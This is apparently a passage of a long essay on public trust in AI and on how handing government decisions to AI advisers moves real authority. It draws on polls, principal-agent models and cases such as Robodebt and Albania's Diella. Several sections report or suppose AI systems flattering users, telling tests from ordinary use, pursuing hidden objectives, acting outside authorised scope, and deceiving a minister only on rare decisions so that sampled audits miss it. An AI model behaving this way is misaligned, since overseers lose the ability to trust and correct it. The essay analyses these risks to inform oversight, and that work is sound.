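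American opinion of AI is a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. Figures from the communications firm Edelman, cited by the Swedish business site Realtid in *AI skulle vinna världen, istället växer misstron* ("AI was going to win the world, instead distrust is growing"), put trust in AI at 32% in the United States, 36% in Britain, 39% in Germany, 76% to 77% in India and Nigeria, and 72% to 87% in China, depending on the survey. The global figure fell from 61% in 2019 to 49%. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) also reports that optimism outweighed concern across the 37 countries Gallup surveyed, while Western countries were highly worried. If reliance followed trust, some governments could hand decisions to AI years before others.

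Reliance may not follow trust, though. People also rely on systems because the alternative is slow or expensive, or because their rivals already use one. If an opposition party can work out the cost of a budget in ten minutes, a minister whose officials take a week will be under pressure to do the same, whatever she thinks of the technology. Distrust could still lead to laws that forbid some uses, since politicians tend to notice an 80% majority for human control. But the same voters might punish a government whose human-run services were visibly worse than a neighbouring country's.

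### Whose side the system is on

Few people seem to believe that the companies building AI are on their side. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports that in Quinnipiac's March poll, only 5% thought AI development was led by organisations representing their interests, while 47% thought it was not. Semafor reported a survey by Bentley University and Gallup in which 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had cooled most among young adults.

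TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* reports that 59% of Britons polled viewed AI companies unfavourably, a worse result than arms manufacturers got. The figure was 34% among daily users of AI and 76% among people who had never used it. Using AI may build trust, or people who already like the companies may be more willing to use their products. The American figures count against the first explanation, since use for research rose by 14 points in a year and trust didn't rise.

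People may also judge a system by their opinion of the institutions responsible for it. Biały and colleagues suggest that trust in AI diagnosis may come partly from trust in the health service that uses it. A similar pattern appears in Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026), a survey of 12 countries. Among Peruvians with a favourable view of China, 57% trusted it to regulate AI effectively, compared with 26% of those with an unfavourable view. If that carries over to superintelligent advisers, two citizens could see the same flawless record and still disagree about whether to trust the system, because one dislikes the government or company that runs it.

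In 2026 several laboratories disclosed that their AI agents had acted outside their authorised scope. This weakens the case for trust, which depends on both a system's competence and its staying within the limits people set. Tests measure competence better, but competence doesn't ensure that a system will stay within those limits. Most Americans already worried about this by mid-September, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), though even more worried that people would use AI to harm others. General attitudes hardly changed. In March, 55% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The figure was 53% in a Quinnipiac poll from around the end of September, which the Egyptian news site El Balad covered in *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* ("86% of Americans support imposing independent safety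 standards on AI companies"). The same poll found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

### The verification problem

If people trust a superintelligent adviser because of its record, the record supports that trust only on questions like those it covers. Suppose a finance minister's adviser has made 60 monthly forecasts of tax receipts without a serious error. The minister can be fairly confident that its rate of serious error is below 5%, because at that rate it would have only a 4.6% chance of such a run (0.95⁶⁰). This calculation assumes that the next question comes from the same pool as the first 60. The record is therefore good evidence that the adviser can forecast next month's receipts, but much weaker evidence that it can predict what a tax rise would do over thirty years. The minister cannot use the record to judge whether the rise would be fair to pensioners,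 because nobody will ever be able to check the adviser's answers to questions of that kind.

She faces the same problem with human experts, but she knows roughly which human abilities go together. An economist who has been careful about receipts for five years is unlikely to be very careless about pensions. Nobody yet has comparable experience with artificial minds, and Bostrom warns that they might make mistakes no human would make.

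Training can make the problem worse. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers. This favors correct answers when raters can check them, but when they can't, an answer only has to seem right, and agreeing with the rater helps. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate.

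Flattery has a similar effect. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' behaviour about 50% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving somebody. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people who received flattering advice about a quarrel became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again.

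Users sometimes notice when an AI system flatters them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had become excessively flattering, and the company later said that giving weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. A more capable system would presumably flatter more subtly. If a minister prided herself on her independence, it might disagree with her on small matters and support her on large ones. Few people expect to catch such problems unaided. AP-NORC found that only 20% of Americans thought it was easy to verify whether information from AI was accurate.

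### Rival systems, audits and delayed answers

People could check one system's answers against a rival's, but this catches fewer errors when both systems tend to make the same ones. If two advisers each give wrong answers 5% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same question only once in 400. If half of each adviser's errors come from a shared source, such as the same training data, both will be wrong about once in 40. Elliot Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them, so one superintelligence may not be a reliable check on another.

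Rival systems may be more useful if they argue with each other. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two models defend opposite answers to questions about a story that the human judges had not read. The judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help. But the models could quote the story, and software confirmed for the judges that the quotations were real. A debate about a tax's effects thirty years from now would have no such text to quote.

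Auditors could also examine the system itself. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could only converse with the model and had no access to its inner workings or training data, failed. A government that buys its adviser from a private company would have only the fourth team's level of access unless its contract or the law gave it more.

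Tests are less informative if a system behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts of tests and of ordinary use to see whether they could tell them apart. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Frontier models have become much more capable since then.

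The most promising check uses real questions whose answers become known later. The minister could keep sealed copies of her adviser's forecasts for an auditor to score once the results are known, or include questions the auditor can already answer. If the system can't tell which answers will be checked, it has to take the same care with all of them. Suppose the auditor investigates a random 5% of the advice and detects any deception in it. A system that misled the minister 100 times would have a 0.6% chance of escaping detection (0.95¹⁰⁰), but one that misled her only once, on the most important decision, would have a 95% chance. She could have the auditor investigate every major decision instead, but that would take much of the time she had hoped to save, and she would have left office before the auditor could check the longest-range advice.

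## How handing over decisions moves power

A finance minister who can check only a few of her AI adviser's recommendations has to decide what to do about the rest. Economists have studied this kind of problem with human experts since the 1980s, asking when a principal should let a better-informed agent decide, knowing that the agent wants something slightly different. Their models suggest that reliance would often move real authority to the systems, as the argument's third premise claims, and that the principal would often be right to let this happen.

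### Taking advice or handing over the decision

Suppose the best rate of sales tax lies somewhere between 15% and 25%, and the minister considers every rate in that range equally likely. The adviser knows the best rate but always prefers a rate one percentage point higher, perhaps because its developer trained it to give too much weight to government debt. Let θ be the best rate, rescaled so that 15% is 0 and 25% is 1. The adviser prefers θ + b, where b is its bias, here one percentage point, or 0.1. The minister's loss is the squared distance between the rate she gets and the best one, so a two-point error is four times as bad as a one-point error.

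If she decides alone, her best choice is 20%. Her expected loss is then 1/12, or 0.083, equivalent to a typical error of 2.9 points. If she delegates, the tax is always one point too high, and her loss is 0.1², or 0.010.

The minister could also ask the adviser for the best rate and then set the tax herself. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a biased expert reports, in effect, only which interval the truth lies in. If she believed the adviser's exact figure, it would add a point to the best rate. She would expect this and subtract a point, so it would add two, and so on until its exact figures meant nothing. It can still credibly tell her whether the best rate is below or above 18%. She then sets 16.5% if she hears "below" and 21.5% if she hears "above". When the best rate is 17%, for example, the adviser would prefer 18%, but 16.5% is closer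 to 18% than 21.5% is, so it has no reason to lie. Her expected loss is 0.031.

The same calculation for other biases gives:

| Adviser's bias (b) | Deciding alone | Taking advice | Delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.30 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

In this example, delegating is better than taking advice whenever the advice has any value. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the adviser can't tell her anything she would believe, and above about 0.29 she does better to ignore the adviser and choose 20% than to delegate. Dessein (2002) found in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* that a principal prefers delegating to asking for advice as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty.

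That uncertainty matters as much as the bias. If the best rate could lie anywhere in a range of 20 points instead of 10, the minister's typical error when deciding alone would double, and the minister would do better to delegate as long as the bias was no more than 5.8 points, instead of 2.9. It can therefore be rational for officials to hand decisions to a system during a war or a bank run, when they know least, even if they would not accept its bias in quieter times. If other people's AI systems made the economy harder for officials to follow, they would have the same reason to delegate all the time.

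Dessein found that keeping a veto typically leaves a principal, such as the minister, worse off than delegating without one, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. An adviser that expects the minister to reject some proposals will adjust them toward what she would accept, so the proposals reveal less of what it knows. This finding assumes that she knows roughly how biased the adviser is.

A minister may also be wrong about whom she is delegating to. Liang models a minister who can hear from a well-informed junior official only through a senior official with his own aims. Delegation can then do worse than in Dessein's model. An AI adviser's recommendations would also often reach a minister through others, such as the officials who write its instructions or the company that updates it.

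### A small chance of a very bad adviser

Suppose there is a 95% chance that the adviser's bias is only 0.05 and a 5% chance that it is 1, in which case the adviser would set the tax rate ten points too high. The expected loss from delegating is 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 1², or 0.052, which is still lower than the 0.083 from deciding alone. If the chance of a bad adviser is 10%, the expected loss rises to 0.102, and the minister should keep the decision. Delegating is better only when that chance is below about 8%.

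If the chance of getting the bad adviser is 5%, that adviser accounts for about 95% of the expected loss. Improving the good adviser would therefore barely reduce the loss, while evidence that ruled out the bad one would remove most of it. The worse the bad adviser could be, the more confident the minister needs to be of getting the good one. If the bad adviser's bias were 3 instead of 1, delegating would be worthwhile only if the chance of getting that adviser were below 0.9%.

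She could protect herself by forbidding any rate above 25%. A bad adviser would then always choose 25%, for an expected loss of a third instead of 1, and delegating would be worthwhile as long as the chance of a bad adviser was no more than 24%. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws similar advice from American administrative law, which has long dealt with agencies that know more than the legislators and judges overseeing them. Congress has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and has to be extremely explicit if it wants the agency to settle a question of major significance. Caputo suggests that people might likewise refuse to delegate some decisions about governing AI, such as the thresholds for critical risks, or delegate them only with substantial human oversight.

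Limits like these work only if they cover the real danger. A cap on the sales tax would not stop an adviser from misstating the deficit while keeping the rate below 25%.

Expected losses also leave out the difference between relying on many advisers and relying on one. If a thousand ministries each rely on a different human expert and 5% of experts are bad, about fifty ministries suffer. If they all rely on copies of one system that has a 5% chance of being bad, there is a 95% chance that none of them suffers and a 5% chance that all of them do. The expected loss is the same, but if the shared system is bad, there might be no well-run ministry left to learn from.

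### Formal and real authority

The minister could also keep the legal right to decide and still lose control. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a principal who can always overrule her agent. She has probability E of learning enough to choose for herself, and the agent has probability e of learning enough to make a proposal. If she is informed, she picks the option she likes best. If only the agent is informed, she approves its proposal, because it is probably decent and choosing blindly could be disastrous. The agent therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)e.

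If a minister masters nine questions in ten (E = 0.9) and her adviser has an answer half the time (e = 0.5), the adviser controls 5% of decisions. If she masters only one in ten (E = 0.1) and the adviser nearly always has an answer (e = 0.95), it controls 86%, even though her formal authority is the same.

She may have good reasons to let this happen. Suppose her favourite option on any question is worth 1 to her, and the adviser's favourite 0.8 on average. With the mediocre adviser, studying a single question closely is worth 0.94. If she instead spreads the same attention over nine questions and uses the better adviser, each is worth 0.78, for a total of 7.1. On average she still decides 0.9 questions herself, as before, while the adviser decides 7.7. Some of the adviser's authority would therefore be over matters nobody in the ministry previously had time for, and she might not feel she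 had lost anything.

A better adviser also gives a minister less reason to check the advice. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the minister's benefit from studying a question herself is proportional to 1 − αe. Here e is the probability that the adviser learns what each option would yield, and α is the value to the minister of the adviser's favourite option relative to her own favourite (0.8 in this example). The benefit is 0.6 with the mediocre adviser and 0.24 with the better one. If α and e both reached 0.99, it would be 0.02, and few ministers would study the question themselves.

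Aghion and Tirole also show that a principal is more likely to approve a proposal without much checking when the decision is urgent. Having several supervisors can weaken oversight further, because each may leave the checking to the others. If every party in a coalition cabinet assumes that another has examined the budget, the cabinet might control its adviser less well than one diligent minister would.

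Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, suggest that delegation and organisational rules can give authority to a machine's output, even if the machine doesn't understand its role as a human would. For example, a ministry might require officials to write a memo whenever they depart from the system's recommendation but not when they follow it. Agreeing would then be less work, and probably safer for their careers.

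In Deimen and Szalay's model, one division of an organisation honestly reports its conclusions to another, but not the observations behind them. The second division takes the advice at face value, so the informed division gets its way whichever of them has formal authority. Authority can therefore move even when advice is honest, and a minister might have no say in what a perfectly honest AI adviser recommends.

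Some kinds of reliance shift little power. An engineer who tells a minister what load a bridge will bear gains real authority only over that figure. A superintelligent adviser could also tell the minister whether to build the bridge, where to put it, and how to explain the cost to voters. She loses more control over the decision with each of these questions she stops thinking about.

Outsiders would find it hard to tell how much authority had moved from the minister to her adviser. An auditor could count how often she overruled it, but a low count could mean either that she had lost control or that she had so much that the adviser proposed only what she liked. Aghion and Tirole point out that an agent that expects a refusal may never make the proposal. They also suggest looking at whom people court. If lobbyists turned their attention from the minister to the engineers who trained her adviser,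 that would be fairly good evidence that authority had moved.

### Approving every decision

A popular safeguard is to require a person to approve everything the system decides. Suppose an official needs half an hour to check a recommendation properly, so she can check 16 in an eight-hour day. If the system sends her 20 recommendations a day, E is 0.8, and with e at 0.95 the system controls 19% of them. If it sends 320, E falls to 0.05 and the system controls about 90%. She signs every recommendation in both cases, so someone who read only the rules would not see the change.

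The ministry could limit how many recommendations each official may approve in a day, but it would then have to hire more officials or give up much of the speed it bought the system for. It could also let each official choose which cases to study, which helps if they can tell which ones are important before studying them.

Caputo describes another approach, in which overseers check the process when they cannot judge the result. American courts often lack the expertise to say whether an agency made the right decision, but they can check whether it considered the evidence and gave its true reasons rather than a justification it made up later. Caputo proposes similar duties for AI systems, and thinks that techniques for monitoring their reasoning or examining their inner workings might eventually provide a better guarantee than courts get from human agencies. That would require the techniques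 to work on systems much more capable than the people using them. A court can also spend months on one case, while the official in this example has 90 seconds for each.

How hard people work depends partly on whether their work affects the outcome. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans, 2020) models a principal who can give a decision to a human agent or an AI. The AI's choices may match the principal's aims better, but the human must make an effort to learn which option is best, and has less reason to do so if the AI will decide anyway. A principal who needs that effort is therefore more likely to leave the human in charge, and may even invest less in making the AI reliable. Keeping people motivated also has a practical benefit, because AI systems are often worse than humans at handling unusual circumstances,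 such as erratic drivers (Miller, 2020).

This is a good argument for keeping people in charge of imperfect systems, but it weakens as the systems improve. If a superintelligence handled the unusual cases better too, the principal would have little use for the human's effort. Aghion and Tirole find that human subordinates investigate more when their boss can't overrule them, which is one of the main reasons to give them formal authority, but software presumably doesn't need that incentive. A minister could keep the right to overrule her AI adviser without making it less thorough, although she would still need the time and knowledge to use that right.

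### Why delegation is hard to reverse

A minister who dislikes the results can in principle take the decision back, but whether she can in practice depends on how badly she would manage without the agent. *Competence versus control* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a problem of power that would exist even without hidden information. A ruler who governs through intermediaries wants competent ones, but their competence gives them leverage, because the ruler needs what they provide and fears the trouble they could cause. Controlling them tightly limits what they can achieve. For instance, a king who hires mercenaries wants an army strong enough to win the war, but that army may also be able to refuse to leave afterwards.

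An AI adviser would create a similar dilemma. The minister could forbid it to recommend any policy that her officials can't understand, but she would then lose the policies that only a superintelligence could devise. If she allowed those policies, her budget would soon depend on arrangements that only the AI could run.

For a minister, software has some advantages over mercenaries. She can keep an old version as a fallback, run two systems side by side, or switch one off without taking away anyone's livelihood, as she would by dismissing a mercenary. These options shift much of the leverage to whoever controls the software. If one company supplied the only AI adviser capable of running the tax system, it could raise its price every year, even if the adviser was completely loyal to the minister.

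People also lose skills they stop using. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* examined doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28% of patients in the three months before the introduction and 22% in the three months after. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload may explain part of the drop. Still, the doctors were experienced, and the drop appeared within three months.

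The tax model shows how a loss of skill makes delegation harder to reverse. Suppose the ministry's economists can narrow the best rate down to a range of five points. The minister then does better deciding herself than delegating to an adviser whose bias exceeds 1.4 points. Ten years later the economists have retired, nobody has replaced them, and her range is back to ten points. She now does better keeping the adviser even if its bias is as high as 2.9 points, about twice the earlier limit.

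Aghion and Tirole consider a related arrangement in which the principal lets the agent act and can reverse the decision later, at some loss to herself. She reverses it only when the harm from the decision exceeds that loss. One of their examples is impeachment, which a legislature can use to remove a president but will not attempt over a minor disagreement. As a ministry's skills decline, the loss from reversing a decision grows, so the ministry has to tolerate larger mistakes.

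The remedy is for the ministry's economists to keep practising. They could set some minor taxes themselves every year, as airlines have pilots practise flying by hand. This would produce worse decisions and cost money now, for a benefit that might never arrive. Finance ministries tend to target that kind of spending when they need to make cuts.

### Competition and slow adoption

Even people who foresee all this may feel they have to delegate. Suppose each of two rival trading firms gains 3 if it alone hands decisions to a fast AI system and loses 3 if only its rival does. A firm that delegates also loses 1 because it has less control. Delegating therefore leaves a firm with a gain of 2 instead of 0 if its rival holds back, and a loss of 1 instead of 3 if its rival delegates too. Since delegating is better for each firm whatever its rival does, both delegate, and each ends up 1 worse off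 than if neither had. Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition among companies and militaries will push people to give up more and more control in this way.

This pressure is probably strong in finance, cyber defence and war, where a delay of seconds can cause serious losses. It is weaker in a tax office, because taxpayers can't switch to a faster one. But tax offices deal with firms that do face competition. If those firms used AI to find a hundred new loopholes a week and officials could close only three, the tax office would come under pressure too.

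Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons to expect delegation to be slow. *AI as Normal Technology* points out that electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after the first central power station, because factories first had to be rebuilt around it. It also reports that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect firms that lose control of their AI systems to do worse commercially, because poorly controlled systems make too many mistakes. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using its "thinking" models on a given day, almost a year after those models became available.

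Figures from 2026 partly support them. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, it would take nearly five more years to reach half. Large companies are moving faster. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, up from 27% a year earlier. However, the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

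Delegation has been much faster inside at least one AI company. Anthropic (2026) reported that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to make these ratings, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Anthropic faces fierce competition and understands the technology unusually well, so its pace is a poor guide to how quickly a finance ministry would delegate.

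Adoption figures don't measure how much authority institutions have given to AI. A firm counts as using AI whether it lets a system set every price or only correct the spelling in its letters. If central banks, armies and the largest companies were the first to delegate many of their decisions, much of the power in a society could move while the national adoption figure was still low.

Narayanan and Kapoor's point about control is strongest for today's systems, because companies have commercial reasons to supervise a system that makes expensive mistakes. But the same reasons would lead companies to supervise a system less once it made fewer mistakes than the people checking it. Slow adoption is valuable mainly because it gives institutions time to keep their skills, write limits into the law and find out which systems deserve trust. It helps little if they spend that time approving whatever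 the system proposes.

### Fixed goals and changing minds

All the tax calculations assume that there is a best rate, θ, and that the minister would recognise it if she knew everything the adviser knows. If she has not decided how much she cares about pensioners compared with parents, there is no θ yet, and nobody can say how biased the adviser is. Members of a cabinet may also each have a different θ, in which case an adviser perfectly loyal to the prime minister would be biased from the point of view of everyone who disagrees with her.

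The models also treat the principal's preferences as fixed, although advisers often change people's minds. Suppose that after three years with her adviser, the minister comes to share its view of government debt. The adviser still sets the tax a point higher than she would once have wanted, but she now wants that rate too. By the model's measure, her loss has fallen from 0.010 to zero, so delegation looks like a complete success.

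A minister who comes to agree with an AI adviser may simply have learned something. People often change their minds because an expert has shown them a fact or argument they had missed, and a minister who never did so would be a bad one. But a sufficiently persuasive adviser could win her agreement without being right, and she couldn't tell which had happened by consulting her own judgement, because the adviser may have changed it. Before the conversations begin, she could write down what she wants and why, and later ask people who have never used the system to compare that record with what she wants by then. They could at least tell her how much her views had changed, though they might not be able to tell her whether the change was justified.

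## What governments have already handed over to automated systems

The minister and her AI adviser are invented, but for decades governments have used automated systems to make or shape decisions about millions of people. None of these systems is close to superintelligent, and one of the most damaging did little more than divide one number by another. Their history is still the best evidence of what happens to responsibility when a government automates decisions, and of how long mistakes can last.

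### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, widely known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments from people on welfare. The system compared the income people had reported each fortnight with the annual income on their tax records. If it found an apparent overpayment, it sent a debt notice without human oversight, according to The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’*. Officials had previously investigated such mismatches themselves, often by asking employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to prove that the debt was wrong.

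The scheme relied on income averaging, which assumes that people earn their annual income in equal amounts every fortnight. Suppose a student receives A$500 a fortnight in benefits for the first half of the year and earns nothing. She then finds a job, stops claiming, and earns A$2,000 in each of the remaining 13 fortnights, or A$26,000 in all. The benefit in this example falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200 in a fortnight (the real rules were more complicated). She has reported everything correctly and owes nothing. But averaging spreads the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so the system treats her as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight when she was claiming. At that income she should have received only A$100, so the system calculates an overpayment of A$400 a fortnight, or A$5,200 in total.

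This was a simple rule, not AI. It gives the right result for people with a steady wage but fails for those with irregular work, who are the people likely to need benefits for part of a year.

Ministers and senior officials kept formal authority throughout. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the official inquiry that reported in 2023, the Department of Human Services developed the proposal and the Minister for Social Services put it forward as a budget measure. They also had reason to know the scheme was unlawful. Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes the report's conclusion that people knew from the start that the scheme was inconsistent with social security law. The inquiry heard evidence that bureaucrats had ignored advice about this (The New Daily, 2023).

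The Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people through its Robodebt scheme, according to ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’*, and recovered over A$750 million of it. The Royal Commission found that the scheme's use of income averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" that had traumatised people "on the off-chance they might owe money".

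Correction took years, although some appeals succeeded early. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department accepted those rulings for the people concerned but kept sending notices to other people. It did not appeal to the tribunal's higher level, which published its decisions, so other recipients had no published ruling to cite. The final report also criticised two official watchdogs, the offices of the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner, according to barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

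The scheme ended only when it reached the Federal Court in 2019. The government settled for A$1.2 billion in 2020 and in 2025 agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The Royal Commission heard 115 witnesses and made 57 recommendations. According to JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023), the commission also referred several people for civil or criminal prosecution, naming them only in a sealed chapter.

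### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance that covers part of their childcare fees. From 2013 it used a risk-classification model to score applications, and officials checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model used the lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk factor. The model gave officials no reasons for a high score, so they often didn't know what problem to look for.

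Officials stopped payments, which the model could not do itself. They applied a law that parliament had passed, and the highest administrative court interpreted it as strictly as they did. Under that interpretation, a parent who could not show that she had paid her full share of the fees might lose the whole year's allowance. Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year, the allowance covers €10,000, and a mother can prove that she paid only €1,500 of her €2,000 share. She would have to repay €417 if the allowance were reduced in proportion, but €10,000, or 24 times as much, under the all-or-nothing rule.

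Officials made other harsh choices without using the model. In 2014 a fraud team stopped the allowances of about 300 families because it suspected the childminding agency they used. Officials also decided that many parents had acted with intent or gross negligence, and then refused them an affordable repayment plan. Politicians had been demanding a tougher approach since a 2013 scandal over benefit fraud by Bulgarian gangs.

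The model influenced whom officials investigated, but the law and the officials determined the consequences for families. If the authority had picked cases at random, it would have discriminated less, but the parents it picked would have faced the same debts. A more accurate model might have done more damage, because it would have found more parents with small gaps in their paperwork, and the rule would have ruined them too.

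The affair affected tens of thousands of parents, some of whom lost their homes. In *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), a parliamentary committee concluded that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and it blamed parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority and ministers. The administrative court had abandoned its strict interpretation in October 2019. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. The government promised recognised victims at least €30,000 each, but many waited years for a decision.

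The whole Dutch cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. But two months later Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won the most seats in the general election, and he led the next government as well.

### Norway's pre-filled tax returns

Most automated administration never makes the news. In Norway, employers, banks and public agencies send their figures to the tax authority, which uses them to fill in people's tax returns and calculates the tax by computer. Since 2008, most employees who agree with the figures have not had to do anything, because the authority treats silence as acceptance.

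The tax authority keeps formal authority over the assessment, and taxpayers remain responsible for correcting errors and omissions. They can change a return for up to three years, or appeal. Nothing comparable to Robodebt has followed, although both systems match people against income data from elsewhere.

One difference is that Norwegian employers report pay every month, so the authority rarely has to guess when somebody earned it. Taxpayers also see the figures before the decision instead of receiving a demand afterwards. Australia has since fixed its faulty automation partly by moving in the same direction, and now fills in many welfare recipients' income reports with data that employers send each payday.

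A lack of reported problems does not prove that pre-filled tax returns are accurate. A commuter who leaves hers unchanged might miss a travel deduction that the tax authority had no data to fill in, and nobody would tell her. But she would lose only a modest sum and would not be accused of fraud. Governments that want to automate safely could reasonably start where mistakes do little harm and the people affected can easily spot them.

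### Albania's Diella

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a chatbot called Diella as a member of his new cabinet. Diella would manage and award all public tenders, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune (2025), and Rama said it would help make them "100% free of corruption". Nobody had previously announced delegating this kind of responsibility to AI at cabinet level.

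Until then, Diella had only helped people use the state's online services, a job it began in January 2025. Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*, an Albanian report on the court case over its appointment, gives the government's figures of 972,000 interactions and 36,000 digitally stamped documents by that September. Stamping a requested certificate involves far less discretion than choosing who will build a road.

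Diella, the first AI minister, does not legally hold the office of minister. The president's decree made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister", and 39 opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike this out. The court rejected their request in October 2026. It described Diella as a platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, and said the decrees had not made it a member of the Council of Ministers, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026). The court added that using a technological system cannot create, extend, transfer or replace the powers that the law gives to officials, and that responsibility always stays with the official or body that holds the power.

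The judges found that they could not review the appointment on the grounds the opposition had chosen. *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke*, a report by the Bosnian Serb broadcaster ATV, stresses that the judges did not confirm the appointment as constitutional.

Diella has apparently not awarded a single tender. Almost a year after the announcement, the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). When the government presented a new model for centralised procurement in November 2026, Rama said that work on a new electronic procurement system was ready to begin and that Diella was "being prepared" to help at every stage, while people would still make the decisions, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*.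 Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* adds that he announced a second system, Gjoni, and promised that anyone with doubts could check the process by hand. Diella was originally meant to award every contract, but the plan is now for it to assist the officials who award them.

Rama also said that procedures without open competition had fallen from 31% of the total in 2012 to 2.4% in the last full year. If those figures are right, most of the improvement came from ordinary reforms, since it happened before Diella had any part in tenders.

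Prosecutors are investigating the agency that built Diella. IntelliNews reports that they have charged its director and deputy director with breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation. Neither had been indicted by August 2026, and Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders. The case still exposes a weakness in the original idea. Suppose an official writes the requirements for a road contract so that only his cousin's firm can meet them. An incorruptible evaluator would choose that firm every time, and the record would show no wrongdoing. To prevent this, governments would have to delegate much more, giving the system authority over how officials write tenders as well as over who wins them.

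### The United Arab Emirates' plan

The United Arab Emirates has announced a more ambitious plan than any of these governments. In April 2026 it said it would move half of its government sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. Sharjah 24's *UAE to deploy Agentic AI across 50% of government within 2 years* (2026), which carried the state news agency's text, defines agentic AI as advanced systems that can decide and act autonomously. These systems would manage operations, execute decisions and introduce improvements "without human intervention", according to Middle East AI News' *UAE to deploy agentic AI across 50% of government*.

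Formal authority stays with the Cabinet and the federal ministries. A taskforce under the minister of cabinet affairs runs the project, and Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a vice-president, oversees it. Officials met in August to start a more detailed phase, with the stated principle "human leads, AI enables", according to the technology site Noqta. That principle could still let software decide individual cases under rules written by people. But a shopkeeper whose licence application is rejected would want to know whether a person had looked at it.

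The approvals so far cover preparation and a first set of services. The Dubai Media Office reports that the Cabinet approved a programme to train 80,000 federal employees and a list of first-phase federal services, grouped into those for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Advances Agentic AI Agenda With Federal Framework for Ministries*, the Cabinet later adopted an implementation strategy for ministries.

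The government has apparently not published a list of tasks that it will keep from AI, so it is unclear whether the state can refuse a visa or fine a business without a person making the decision. This matters especially in a country where most residents are foreigners who need a permit to stay.

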